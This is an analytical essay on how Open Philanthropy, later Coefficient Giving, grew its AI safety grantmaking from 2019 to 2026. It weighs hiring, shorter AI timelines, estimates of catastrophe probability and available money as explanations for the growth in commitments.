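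The rejection email gave some idea of what successful candidates had in common. They already knew the field, proposed projects that were plausibly important and neglected, and did well on a short written assignment that tested their reasoning under uncertainty. The email gave no individual feedback. Zealley had named the lack of it as the most common complaint in the funder's surveys of candidates in 2023, and said the number of applicants made individual feedback impractical.

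### A shortage of candidates or a high standard

The shortage of candidates for technical posts looks real. Few people applied at first, the senior search failed, and the work competed with research jobs that paid more and suited many of the same people better. The funder had some control over pay, but raising it could not have created many more experienced safety researchers who wanted to stop doing research.

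Governance hiring depended more on the high bar Muehlhauser had chosen to keep. Hazell called the rounds "very competitive" but wished that more people who knew the field well had applied. Plenty of people wanted the jobs, so the number of hires depended heavily on how high the team set its bar and how many newcomers its managers could supervise.

It is hard to tell whether the hiring bar was in the right place, because the applicants just below it never got to make grants. In 2023, Rose tentatively guessed that it had been "somewhat too high in the past". He thought uncertainty about strategy was part of the reason, since a team that does not know what it will be doing next year wants people who can do almost anything. Favaloro's appointment also suggests that he was right, at least about the technical team.

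Muehlhauser's figures also make a very high hiring bar hard to defend. If one missing grantmaker leaves $30 million unspent for a year, even a recruit who granted half that amount with sound judgement would be worth far more than a salary and some of a manager's time. The main counterargument is that a weak grantmaker may fund harmful projects or need so much supervision that better colleagues get less done.

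That risk varies by task. Finding a founder for a new organisation usually requires much more independent judgement than renewing an established group's grant at about the same size. Peter Slattery, another forum commenter, proposed that Coefficient Giving let many more people start with very small grants or part-time work, then give larger budgets to those who did well. The MATS placements partly do this for the technical team, but each fellow still needs a mentor, and two of the four mentors are grantmakers who are already short of time.

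## Spending compared with staff numbers

In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to the same work that year, about six times as much. The AI teams seem to have roughly doubled over a slightly longer period. Hiring therefore contributed, but most of the growth came from each grantmaker moving more money. The technical team may have been an exception in 2025.

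### The figures year by year

The totals for 2024 to 2026 come from Coefficient Giving. Earlier totals come from outsiders who added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, put the 2023 total for all AI safety at about $46 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, tried to separate technical work from policy.

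The best early source on staff numbers is *New roles on my team* (2023), a recruitment post in which Ajeya Cotra compared her team with the others. For 2026, the count is an outside estimate from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders, which estimated in the middle of that year that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's 70 grant staff focused on AI safety.

| Year | AI commitments | Technical safety alone | AI grantmaking staff |
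|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gap | Gap | Technical 2; other teams gap |
| 2020 | Gap | Gap | Technical up to 3.5; other teams gap |
| 2021 | Gap | Gap | Technical about 3.5, until three people left; other teams gap |
| 2022 | Gap | $25 million (Cotra) or $62 million (database) | Technical: no dedicated lead until autumn; other teams gap |
| 2023 | $46 million (database) | $25 million by mid-October (Cotra) or $43 million (database) | Technical 2, governance 5, capacity building 8 (October) |
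| 2024 | $168 million | $40–50 million | Gap |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | Technical 3 (autumn); other teams gap |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Gap | About 30 in all (mid-year) |

"Gap" marks a missing figure. The database figures for technical safety leave out evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million for 2019. That figure can't fill the 2019 gap because it covers everyone in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. By Cotra's account, technical giving in the several years before 2022 was considerably lower than the roughly $25 million given in 2022.

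The early technical team was small and changed often. In April 2019 Open Philanthropy introduced Catherine Olsson as a senior programme associate for AI, working with Daniel Dewey, who led the programme at first. Cotra thought that by 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was running a team of three, plus half of Asya Bergal's time. Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants and Bergal the smaller ones until Cotra took over.

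The bulletin also gives a figure of 70 full-time staff for Coefficient Giving's AI safety work, which includes a share of the people in operations, communications and partnerships. Comparing that figure with the 15 people on the three AI teams in October 2023 would overstate the growth in grantmakers as almost fivefold, when it was closer to twofold.

It is also unclear whether the $168 million and $351 million include governance grants. Coefficient Giving's label for these figures does not mention policy, and the governance team directed over $140 million in 2025. The bulletin counted about $400 million in public AI grants that year, more than the official $351 million, which suggests the official series leaves out at least some policy work. The 30 staff, however, probably include governance grantmakers. If the governance team kept roughly the same share of the staff, this mismatch distorts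 the amount spent per grantmaker more than the growth in that amount.

### Why the totals disagree

Coefficient Giving has published three figures for technical spending in 2024: $40 million in its autumn 2025 job advert, $46 million in its 2026 letter, and "roughly $50 million" in Berger's March 2025 review. The figures may differ because some grants were on the border between technical work and fieldbuilding, or because some were approved near the end of a year. Depending on the figure used, spending in 2025 was between 3.1 and 3.9 times the 2024 level.

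The disagreement over 2022 is much larger. Cotra estimated about $25 million, while *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $62 million even without evaluations. Its author sorted most grants by title alone and treated everything outside policy as technical, including fieldbuilding. That count shows technical giving falling by 30% between 2022 and 2023, whereas by Cotra's figures, giving in 2023 had already matched the 2022 total by mid-October and probably exceeded it by the end of the year. It is therefore unclear whether technical spending was rising or falling before 2024.

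The same post illustrates another problem with the database: grants appear late. In October 2024, the post counted $28 million in technical grants for the year so far, about two-thirds of it for evaluations, and projected that technical grants for everything except evaluations would total $10.8 million by December. Berger later reported that about $25 million of the $50 million total went to benchmarks of AI agents. That leaves roughly $25 million for other technical work, more than twice the projection.

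The organization does not publish every grant, as a governance grantmaker explained in autumn 2025. At the time, its website listed about $240 million in catastrophic-risk grants for the year, while the division expected to make more than $500 million. The bulletin found 226 public AI grants for 2025, although the technical team alone made more than 200.

The database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes in 2024, and about a fifth in 2025. If the same was true of AI grants, an outsider who relied on the database would have underestimated recent growth somewhat, because the missing share was rising. This error is small compared with the one caused by late entries. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counted $63.6 million in AI safety grants, while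 Coefficient Giving later reported $168 million.

Readers can also confuse AI totals with totals for the whole GCR division. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving expected the division to direct around $1 billion, including biosecurity. In May, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that AI grants from Good Ventures alone would reach about $1 billion. The September forecast of over $1 billion also excludes biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million in addition. A reader who mistook the spring forecast for an AI total would miss how much expectations rose during the year.

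Biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million with months of 2026 remaining. This increase of at least fivefold is close to the rise in AI commitments, so at least part of the cause was probably common to the whole division.

Finally, counting multi-year grants in full at the start makes the annual totals uneven. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributed much of the variation in Open Philanthropy's earlier totals to such grants. For example, $11 million for CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, was counted entirely in 2021 although it covered five years. The average AI safety grant up to the end of 2024 was $1.67 million and the median was $257,000, so a few large grants could make a year's total look high or low.

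Monthly spending is an even worse measure of how much work staff can handle. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, twelve times its monthly average for 2025, but this doesn't show that its staff could handle twelve times as much work. It had recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. If that grant fell in August, it made up almost half of the month's total.

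### How much of the growth hiring can explain

Annual commitments equal the number of grantmakers multiplied by dollars per grantmaker. If commitments grow sevenfold while staff double, dollars per grantmaker must have grown 3.5 times, because 2 × 3.5 = 7. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the growth between the two factors:

share due to hiring = ln(staff growth) ÷ ln(spending growth)

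The formula assumes that a new grantmaker moves as much money as an average colleague. It is only arithmetic and does not show why either factor grew.

In the first period, from 2019 to 2022, grants across the division grew more than sevenfold while its programme staff only doubled, according to Berger's March 2024 review. On a log scale, hiring therefore explains at most about 36% of the growth in grants (ln 2 ÷ ln 7). Part of the rest reflects unusual conditions in 2022, when, as Berger acknowledged, FTX's huge commitments had made money seem more abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar for funding.

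For technical AI safety, where giving rose while staff shrank, hiring made a negative contribution in those years.

If the September forecast holds, AI commitments will grow about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. For hiring to account for half of that growth, staff would have to grow by the square root of six, or about 2.4 times. The AI teams had 15 people in October 2023, so they would have needed 37 by 2026. The bulletin's estimate was 30, which means hiring would account for about 39% of the growth.

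That estimate of hiring's share is probably too high, because its starting point is too early. In March 2024 Berger expected the joint hiring round to bring 10 to 15 people into the division. Some would have gone to biosecurity or non-grantmaking jobs, and others may have replaced people who left. But if the AI teams averaged 20 people in 2024, they grew by a factor of only 1.5 by mid-2026, and hiring's share falls to 23%. If they averaged 25, it falls to 10%.

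The bulletin's count is rough, and on the most favourable starting point, an undercount of seven people would be enough to raise hiring's share to half. If the teams started with 20 people in 2024, however, they would have needed 49 by 2026 to reach that share, 19 more than the bulletin counted. An outsider reading staff biographies could easily misjudge what a few people work on, but probably not 19.

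Figures for the whole organization provide a cross-check. Open Philanthropy recommended $650 million across all causes in 2024 and was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its staff grew from an average of about 125 in 2024 to about 180 by the middle of 2026, so hiring accounts for about a third of the growth in spending. New grantmakers account for less than that, since many recent recruits were hired for other roles. The communications team doubled after the end of 2024, and the partnerships team, which works with donors, grew from two people to ten.

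The table collects these estimates, along with two for the technical team.

| Group and period | Spending growth | Staff growth | Share due to hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR division, 2019–2022 | Over 7 times | 2 times | At most 36% |
| AI teams, 2024–2026, from 15 staff | 6 times | 2 times | 39% |
| AI teams, 2024–2026, from 20 staff | 6 times | 1.5 times | 23% |
| Whole organization, 2024–2026 | 3.1 times | 1.4 times | 32% |
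| Technical team, 2024–2025, if staff tripled | 3.4 times | 3 times | 89% |
| Technical team, 2024–2025, from two staff to three | 3.4 times | 1.5 times | 33% |

### The technical team in 2025

Mendel wrote in November 2025, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants. He thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. His account is the best evidence that spending followed hiring. With the 2026 letter's figures of $46 million and $157 million, hiring would explain 89% of the growth. The three conflicting figures for 2024 only move that share between 80% and 96%.

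The headcount matters far more. Mendel also wrote that the team had three grant investigators, so if he was counting investigators, there must have been only one a year earlier. That is possible, since Cotra moved to other work during 2024. But he may have been counting everyone on the team. If there were two investigators in 2024, as there had been the previous autumn, hiring explains only a third.

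Smith reported that Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If the technical team made the grant, it accounted for almost a quarter of the team's total grantmaking that year and a third of the increase over 2024. Redwood was already a grantee when Karnofsky was handling the larger technical grants himself, so the team did not need extra people to find it.

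The other grants, more than 200 in a year, came to about 70 for each of the three technical investigators. Bakerlee, on the biosecurity team, had six to twelve grants under way at once, which would allow 36 to 72 a year if each took two months. The technical investigators were therefore at the top of that range, which makes their complaints about lack of time easy to believe. But on large grants Mendel often worked with a generalist, who checked matters such as the health of the organization's board while he judged the research, so counting only the three investigators understates the labour behind the $157 million.

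The technical team's growth accounted for about $111 million of the $183 million rise in AI commitments in 2025. But commitments were on course to rise by more than $830 million between 2024 and 2026, and the team's growth in 2025 accounts for only about 13% of that.

### The delay between hiring and spending

A fairer test would give new staff time to become productive. Berger wrote in 2024 that the previous year's expansion had been "more about staffing than funding". Grants to reduce catastrophic risks had not yet increased much, and Open Philanthropy had launched the hiring round to raise its capacity in later years.

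The figures for 2024 fit his account. In October 2023 the division's four grantmaking teams had 20 people, so 10 to 15 recruits would have increased their staff by 50% to 75% if nobody left. The database counts in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* show AI safety grants rising by only 38%, from about $46 million to $63.6 million, so dollars per grantmaker may well have fallen that year. Late entries to the database could explain some of the apparent fall, but one would also expect a dip while recruits learn the job and managers train them.

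The technical team followed a similar sequence about a year later. Favaloro's team formed in late 2024 and issued a call for proposals early the next year, aiming to allocate at least $40 million within a few months. By the end of 2025, technical commitments had more than tripled. This growth came within about a year of the team's formation, as the capacity claim predicts.

Open Philanthropy's hiring was partly a result of a decision to spend more. Berger gave two main reasons for the slow technical spending in 2024, the difficulty of making qualified senior hires and disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. He thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to see that progress in AI was making such research more worthwhile. Once its leaders changed their minds, they had a reason both to build a team and to give it more money. A rise in spending after a rise in staff therefore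 doesn't show how much of the increase came from the extra staff and how much from the leaders' change of mind.

The delay explains the growth in 2026 least well, though that year contributed more to the growth than 2025 did. AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to grow nearly threefold in 2026. If recruits take a year to have their main effect, the 2026 increase should have followed a large intake during 2025. But the technical team still had only three grantmakers in autumn 2025 and hoped to add three or four. Even if it filled every post early in 2026, the new recruits would have had their main effect in 2027.

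Coefficient Giving said in its spring 2026 advert that many grantmakers move far more than the average in their first year, and gave over $50 million as an example. Commitments were on course to rise by about $650 million in 2026. Even if four new technical grantmakers had each moved $50 million, their combined $200 million would have been less than a third of that increase. Recruits from the spring round arrived too late to account for much of the rest.

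### Dollars per grantmaker

If the 15 staff in place in October 2023 had made all the AI commitments of 2024, they would have moved about $11 million each. The corresponding figure for 2026 is about $33 million. Technical grantmakers moved more than the average in both periods. Cotra had moved $25 million by mid-October 2023, almost entirely on her own, and the three investigators in 2025 averaged $52 million.

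Larger grants account for part of the rise. Most of the GCR division's grants above $20 million date from 2026.

Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, which is about what the average grantmaker on the AI teams was moving in 2026. But that average includes very large renewals for well-known grantees, such as the more than $70 million over two years that Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended for Redwood in 2026. The funder would probably have made those grants even with one fewer grantmaker. Hiring one more grantmaker therefore probably increases total grants by less than the amount that person handles, although the increase may still be many times their salary.

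Growth accounting can also underrate hiring, because a specialist may help colleagues move more money, which the formula counts as productivity. Replying to Mendel's post, another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said that without Mendel, the grants for interpretability and theory would have been fewer and less effective. Mendel knew those fields well enough to judge proposals faster, and he had improved the call for proposals, which brought in better ones.

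Mendel gives the example of Jason Gross, a researcher who asked him for $10,000 for computing power. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after several conversations, made a $1 million grant to Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, to try to found something ambitious in software verification. They later started a company called Theorem. The grant grew a hundredfold because Open Philanthropy had hired someone with the time and knowledge to suggest it, although in the accounts this looks like an increase in grant size.

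This effect is real, but it probably explains more of the growth in 2025 than in 2026, because the recruits who made such a difference to the technical team were already there when 2026 began. They may have become better at the job, but the teams would have needed many more people like them for this effect alone to triple dollars per grantmaker.

A better defence of the hiring explanation is that grants may have become longer. Suppose the average AI grant covered one year in 2024 and two years in 2026. Support per year would then have grown threefold instead of sixfold, and a doubling of staff would explain about 63% of that growth. Coefficient Giving has not published the average length of its grants, so the true correction is unknown, but its largest recent renewals, for Redwood and Epoch AI, run for two and three years.

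This correction gives a better idea of how quickly grantees' annual budgets can grow. It gives less support to the claim that Open Philanthropy needed more staff before it could commit more money, because a two-year grant also saves a grantmaker from having to handle a renewal the next year. In 2023, when Cotra was spending much of her time on renewals, Open Philanthropy could have made longer grants without hiring anyone.

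## Spending compared with timelines and risk estimates

New staff probably account for less than half of the growth in AI commitments since 2024, so changes in the beliefs of the people directing the money may account for more. They could have come to expect transformative AI sooner, to think it more likely to end in catastrophe, or both. Open Philanthropy's leaders said a fair amount in public about timelines but very little about the probability of catastrophe.

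### What they expected, and when

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Berger quoted this estimate in March 2025 and thought it looked "very prescient".

A dispute in December 2025 revealed much of what Karnofsky believed later. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy had expected AI too late, had rated the danger too low, and had based its funding on both errors. He asked insiders to show that he was wrong. One reply can be identified as Karnofsky's because its writer had overseen the funder's work on AI risk between 2016 and 2022. He pointed to his estimates from November 2021, which put the chance of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had held similar views for several years before that, so his timelines had hardly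 moved between 2016 and 2021. By the time of the dispute, he thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

Cotra publicly changed her mind sooner. In 2020 she completed a long report for Open Philanthropy that used biological comparisons, including the human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model. The report then projected when someone could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

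In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds. Her main reason was that AI might not need to do most of a scientist's work before it transformed the world. If it could automate AI research, the faster progress might soon give it the remaining abilities. She didn't trust the exact figures, and she noted that she had an incentive to revise them too slowly, because a big revision would make her earlier report look worse.

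Cotra's next dated estimate used a different milestone. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, her median was 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. That points to about 2036. Her estimate was much later than that of Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, who said four years, but earlier than that of Ege Erdil of Epoch, who said 40.

In his annual reviews, Berger described only the direction in which his expectations about AI were moving, without giving specific estimates. In March 2024 he wrote that rapid advances had led him to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI", though he still spoke of its impact over the next few decades. A year later he said that timelines had "seemingly shortened". In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, he admitted that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. He had started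 each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down.

Oehlsen gave no number either. In Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, she said her timelines had shortened because of new capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. She wrote that transformative AI "may arrive soon" and that many experts now thought it could come within the next few years.

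Karnofsky stepped down in 2023 and Cotra gave up the technical portfolio in 2024, so the people who gave timelines and risk estimates were not in charge when spending rose fastest. Cotra's later views are those of a former Open Philanthropy colleague. For example, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts from mid-January already felt "much too conservative" the following month.

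### The probability of catastrophe

In his best-known statement on risk, from August 2022, Karnofsky expressed little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, as a commenter recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. That range is too wide to derive a budget from. In December 2025 he said that he would now lower the top of it to perhaps 50%. His view of the risk therefore became, if anything, slightly less pessimistic over a period in which his timelines shortened by decades.

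Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed about the risk from AI. In a survey in about 2021, four of them gave probabilities of 50%, 50%, 35% and 6% that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A report by Joe Carlsmith, another researcher there, put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%, and Yudkowsky treated that as the organization's view. One person with some inside knowledge, replying to Yudkowsky, thought about 10% was a fair summary of the organization's view in 2020.

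Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest in 2023 to test its views on AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for the probability of human-level AI by 2043 and, separately, the probability that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through loss of control over such AI if it arrived by 2070. The contest drew 135 entries, and the winners included essays arguing that markets did not expect such AI within 30 years and that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said that the judges did not endorse every conclusion, and gave no revised estimates from the funder.

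Yudkowsky thought the choice of winners showed that the funder wanted to hear that AI was far away and fairly safe. If he was right, the funder still did not act on that message, since it started recruiting for more than 20 catastrophic-risk posts that September.

Berger said in March 2024 that avoiding bad outcomes from AI had become more important to him because AI would matter more. He didn't say that a bad outcome had become more likely, and a year later he still thought the most likely results of AI progress were "profoundly positive". On the public evidence, a rising estimate of the danger is therefore a poor explanation for the growth in spending, and shorter timelines are a better candidate.

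The table sets the statements beside the AI commitments for each year.

| Date and person | Timelines | Probability of catastrophe | AI commitments that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036 | No number | Gap |
| 2020, Cotra | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 | No number | Gap |
| November 2021, Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | No number | Gap |
| August 2022, Cotra | 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 | No number | Technical only: $25 million or $62 million |
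| August 2022, Karnofsky | No new number | Between 10% and 90% | As above |
| November 2023, Cotra | 50% by about 2036 (remote jobs) | No number | $46 million (database) |
| March 2024, Berger | More transformative outcomes | Direction unclear | $168 million |
| March 2025, Berger | Shorter | No number | $351 million |
| December 2025, Karnofsky (after leaving) | Over 50% by about 2031 | Top of range about 50% | $351 million |
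| March 2026, Berger | Shorter | No number | Over $1 billion expected |
| September 2026, Oehlsen | Shorter | No number | Over $1 billion expected |

### Shorter timelines without more spending, 2022–2023

Cotra revised her timelines in August 2022, and the release of ChatGPT that November persuaded many other people that AI was moving quickly. Yet spending on technical grants did not rise much within a year. The 2023 total was either slightly above the 2022 level or well below it, depending on who counted.

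Cotra wrote in August 2022 that her revised forecast meant, in principle, that AI should receive more money relative to causes such as biosecurity. In practice, she wrote, it changed nothing, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked the capacity to find and evaluate grants. This is better evidence for the capacity claim than most of what the leaders said later, because Cotra was writing about forecasts, more than a year before the public hiring round, and had no post to fill. However, she was still a researcher and had not yet run the technical grants herself.

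Spending in this period is hard to compare with risk estimates because the money available also changed. FTX collapsed three months after she wrote, the funder's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and it paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks. A funder with less money and a higher bar for grants might well keep its spending flat even if its leaders had become much more worried about AI.

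At the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy began a review of how to divide money between catastrophic risks and its other causes. In March 2024 Berger reported that the review favoured more spending on catastrophic risks. He wrote that FTX's collapse had cut expected future funding for those risks by more than half, which by the funder's usual rule of thumb made each remaining dollar more than twice as valuable. He called the growing attention to AI "a more complicated consideration" and gave no figure for his own change of mind. The loss of FTX funding could have led someone to the same conclusion even if their view of AI had not changed.

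Moving the median from 2050 to 2040 may also have changed few decisions about which projects to support, because Open Philanthropy already planned for AI to arrive early. Karnofsky wrote in the 2025 dispute that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". While he ran the AI work, he spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone towards scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought they could do more good there.

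Karnofsky rejected the idea that shorter timelines called for spending as much as possible. Some people had wanted the funder to see how much money it could "shove out the door", and he was glad it had not, "even if I assume we're currently 1 year (or whatever) from AGI". He was defending his own record, but his answer counts against any simple theory in which the budget rises as the expected date of AGI approaches, because by his reasoning a funder could expect AGI next year and still turn down a mediocre grant.

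### The charge that planned spending was too low

The forum reader who called Berger's March 2024 spending plan "wildly conservative" pointed out that many AI timeline forecasts were under ten years, and that a fair share of the people who had studied the question most had medians under five. The reader also cited an estimate that AI accounted for about 10 of the 17 percentage points of existential risk facing humanity over the next century.

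If the funder had doubled its AI spending to the reader's figure of $300 million a year and kept it there for ten years, it would have spent $3 billion, or 15% of the $20 billion the reader thought it could eventually give. If transformative AI then arrived as forecast, most of the fortune would be unspent. Berger also expected to revisit the division of money between causes by the end of 2026. With a median forecast of five years until transformative AI, more than half of the remaining time could have passed by then.

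The reader suggested ways to spend more that would need little supervision, such as fieldbuilding, independent research without mentors, and safety research by AI systems. These would have answered Muehlhauser's reply about staff capacity only if they were good uses of money, and the reader offered no evidence that they were. The reader disclosed a possible bias, since Open Philanthropy's funding affected their career prospects.

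Two other objections are stronger. First, the funder's forecasters had longer timelines than the reader. Four months earlier, Cotra had given a timeline of 13 years. Second, money spent later may do more good. In 2025 Berger expected the returns to technical safety research to grow over the following few years, as models became capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour. A funder with short timelines could therefore still save some of its money for later.

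But later events supported the critic. Within a year, Berger had conceded that technical spending in 2024 was "too slow", and within three years the funder expected to commit about six times as much to AI as in 2024. The reader's estimate of initial spending was also generous. It went as high as $150 million, while outsiders could find only about $46 million in AI safety grants for 2023, although the database was incomplete.

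### Growth in 2025 and 2026

AI commitments doubled in 2025, but timelines are a poor explanation for that growth. In March, Berger still called it an "open" question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. He later recalled "maybe a lull" in AI progress in the middle of the year, and joked that timelines seemed to lengthen every summer. Some forecasters did lengthen their timelines. One moved his median for the full automation of AI research from early 2032 to early 2034 during the year.

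The change was in the leaders' opinion of safety research. Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that by early 2025 better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, so a shortage of money and people now held the field back more than a shortage of useful research paradigms. This belief about AI was consequential, but someone who expected transformative AI in 2050 could have shared it.

The case that timelines influenced spending is much stronger in 2026. Oehlsen listed them as the first reason the AI work was urgent. Forecasters outside the funder also shortened their timelines at about the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

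Shorter timelines also give a funder a reason to spend sooner. Oehlsen pointed out that organizations need time to hire and expand, so a dollar they receive now is worth more than one they receive in two years. That argument is weak if transformative AI is decades away. A 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough to justify working on AI, but a good chance within five years makes the timing of each grant important. This difference may explain why the 2022 revision did not change spending and the 2026 revision did.

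Even so, the size of the increase is hard to explain by shorter timelines alone. If a funder spread a fixed sum evenly over the years until its median date for transformative AI, Cotra's 2022 revision from 28 years to 18 would raise its annual spending by a little over half. If the median then fell from her 13 years in late 2023 to about five years, as Karnofsky's estimate in December 2025 suggests, annual spending would rise 2.6 times. Actual spending rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, which under this rule would require the remaining time to shrink from, say, 12 years to two. Nobody at the funder claims to follow this rule, and the comparison combines estimates from two people who used different definitions. Still, it suggests that the funder was catching up on earlier underspending, had more money to spend, or both.

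Oehlsen's second reason, that she expected a wave of new philanthropy and wanted organizations to be ready to use it, supports the explanation based on money. She added that Coefficient Giving was "scaling across the board", with significant increases for global health and farm animal welfare in the same year. Shorter AI timelines don't obviously explain those increases, so part of the rise in AI spending presumably had the same cause as the rise elsewhere. Oehlsen gave no figures showing how large that part was.

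Rapid progress in AI may have caused several of these changes. It shortens timelines, makes safety research easier to test, draws more people into the field and makes potential donors richer. Spending could therefore rise as timelines shorten, even if the leaders' expectations about dates had only a modest effect on it.

### Hiring as a route from belief to spending

Hiring and shorter timelines can jointly explain higher spending, because a funder that expects AI sooner has a reason to hire staff, who can then make more grants. For example, Open Philanthropy created Zabel's team to prepare for AI arriving soon, so any money the team grants results from both that belief and the hiring.

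The same sequence could apply to the larger growth in technical grants, which followed both the leaders' change of mind about safety research and Favaloro's recruiting. Comparing years with equal staff numbers to isolate the effect of the leaders' beliefs would leave out the part of that effect that came through hiring, while crediting the whole increase to the recruits would ignore why they were hired. It would be more useful to estimate how much these grants would have grown if the leaders had changed their minds but been unable to recruit.

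Open Philanthropy could still have made larger or faster grants with its existing staff. But a funder that expects shorter timelines also has more reason to look for founders, which is slower work. The same belief can therefore raise both spending per grantmaker and the demand for grantmakers in the same year.

Staff may also influence beliefs about AI. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and others to study when AI would arrive, and their work influenced what its leaders and the wider field expected.

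Correlation cannot separate the effect of staff numbers on spending from the effect of concern about AI, because both grew over this period. Both would correlate strongly with spending even if only one of them mattered. There are also few data points. Coefficient Giving has published three comparable totals, for 2024 to 2026, and outsiders provide a less reliable one for 2023. A 2022 figure would make five, but it covers only technical grants, so it isn't comparable. A regression on four points that estimates a baseline, an effect of staff and an effect of timelines has only one degree of freedom left. Adding the donors' available money would make the equation fit the data perfectly whether or not it is true. Timelines also lack a proper data series, since the two people in charge during the growth never gave a number.

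The order of events can be more informative, but a belief published after a budget decision may have preceded it by a year or more. A model of rapid AI takeoff by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added to the sense of urgency in 2023, but someone who helped build it said a basic version existed by December 2021. Another participant in the 2025 dispute recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential.

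This problem affects the spring of 2026 less, because Berger described his beliefs and his spending forecast in the same letter. By 12 March he regarded continued fast progress as the default, and the leadership was paying more attention to short timelines. Yet his forecast for that year's AI giving was cautious, and Muehlhauser did not give his much higher forecast until May.

Outside forecasts show no sign of a second large shift in AI timelines in those weeks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the next revision from Kokotajlo's group, reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. A new belief about timelines therefore doesn't fit the timing of the jump in the spending forecast, and the jump came too soon for new recruits to explain it. The division already held that belief, and the forecast rose after it began a project that spring to speed up its grantmaking.

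## Money, the funding bar and the supply of good projects

Open Philanthropy's leaders implied that money was available when they blamed a shortage of staff. The budget records mostly support this, except for a few months around the end of 2022. But a rich funder may choose not to spend its money in a given year, and its funding bar largely determines how much it holds back.

### The losses of 2022

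Berger wrote in March 2024 that the funder's available assets fell by roughly half over 2022 and then recovered about half of the loss, leaving them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Much of the fall came from a drop in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which Moskovitz still had a large stake. He has gradually moved money out of Meta since, so a similar drop in its share price would now reduce the assets less.

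FTX's collapse disrupted Open Philanthropy's plans, because it had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. The collapse did not reduce Open Philanthropy's own assets, since FTX had never given it money. To value the remaining money, Open Philanthropy used a rule of thumb that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. If the good done is k × ln(F), where F is the field's total funding, one more dollar adds k ÷ F, so halving F doubles the value of the next dollar. The loss of the Future Fund was therefore a reason to move the remaining money towards catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen, which was a reason to spend less on everything.

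Open Philanthropy kept its pause on most new catastrophic-risk commitments until early 2023, when Karnofsky set the new bar. It still had money, since it gave away more than $750 million across all causes that year. Its leaders seem to have stopped because they no longer knew how good a grant had to be. But extra grantmakers could have done little to raise AI spending during those months.

Open Philanthropy's lasting cuts were to global health, where it roughly doubled its funding bar and reduced its giving to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year. It also kept its higher bar for catastrophic risks, but planned to double its spending on them. In 2024 it gave $87 million to GiveWell's charities, according to Berger, and committed about $50 million to technical AI safety. If a lack of money had been limiting the technical grants, its leaders could have moved some from global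 health, though they might not have wanted to, because they deliberately spread money across causes.

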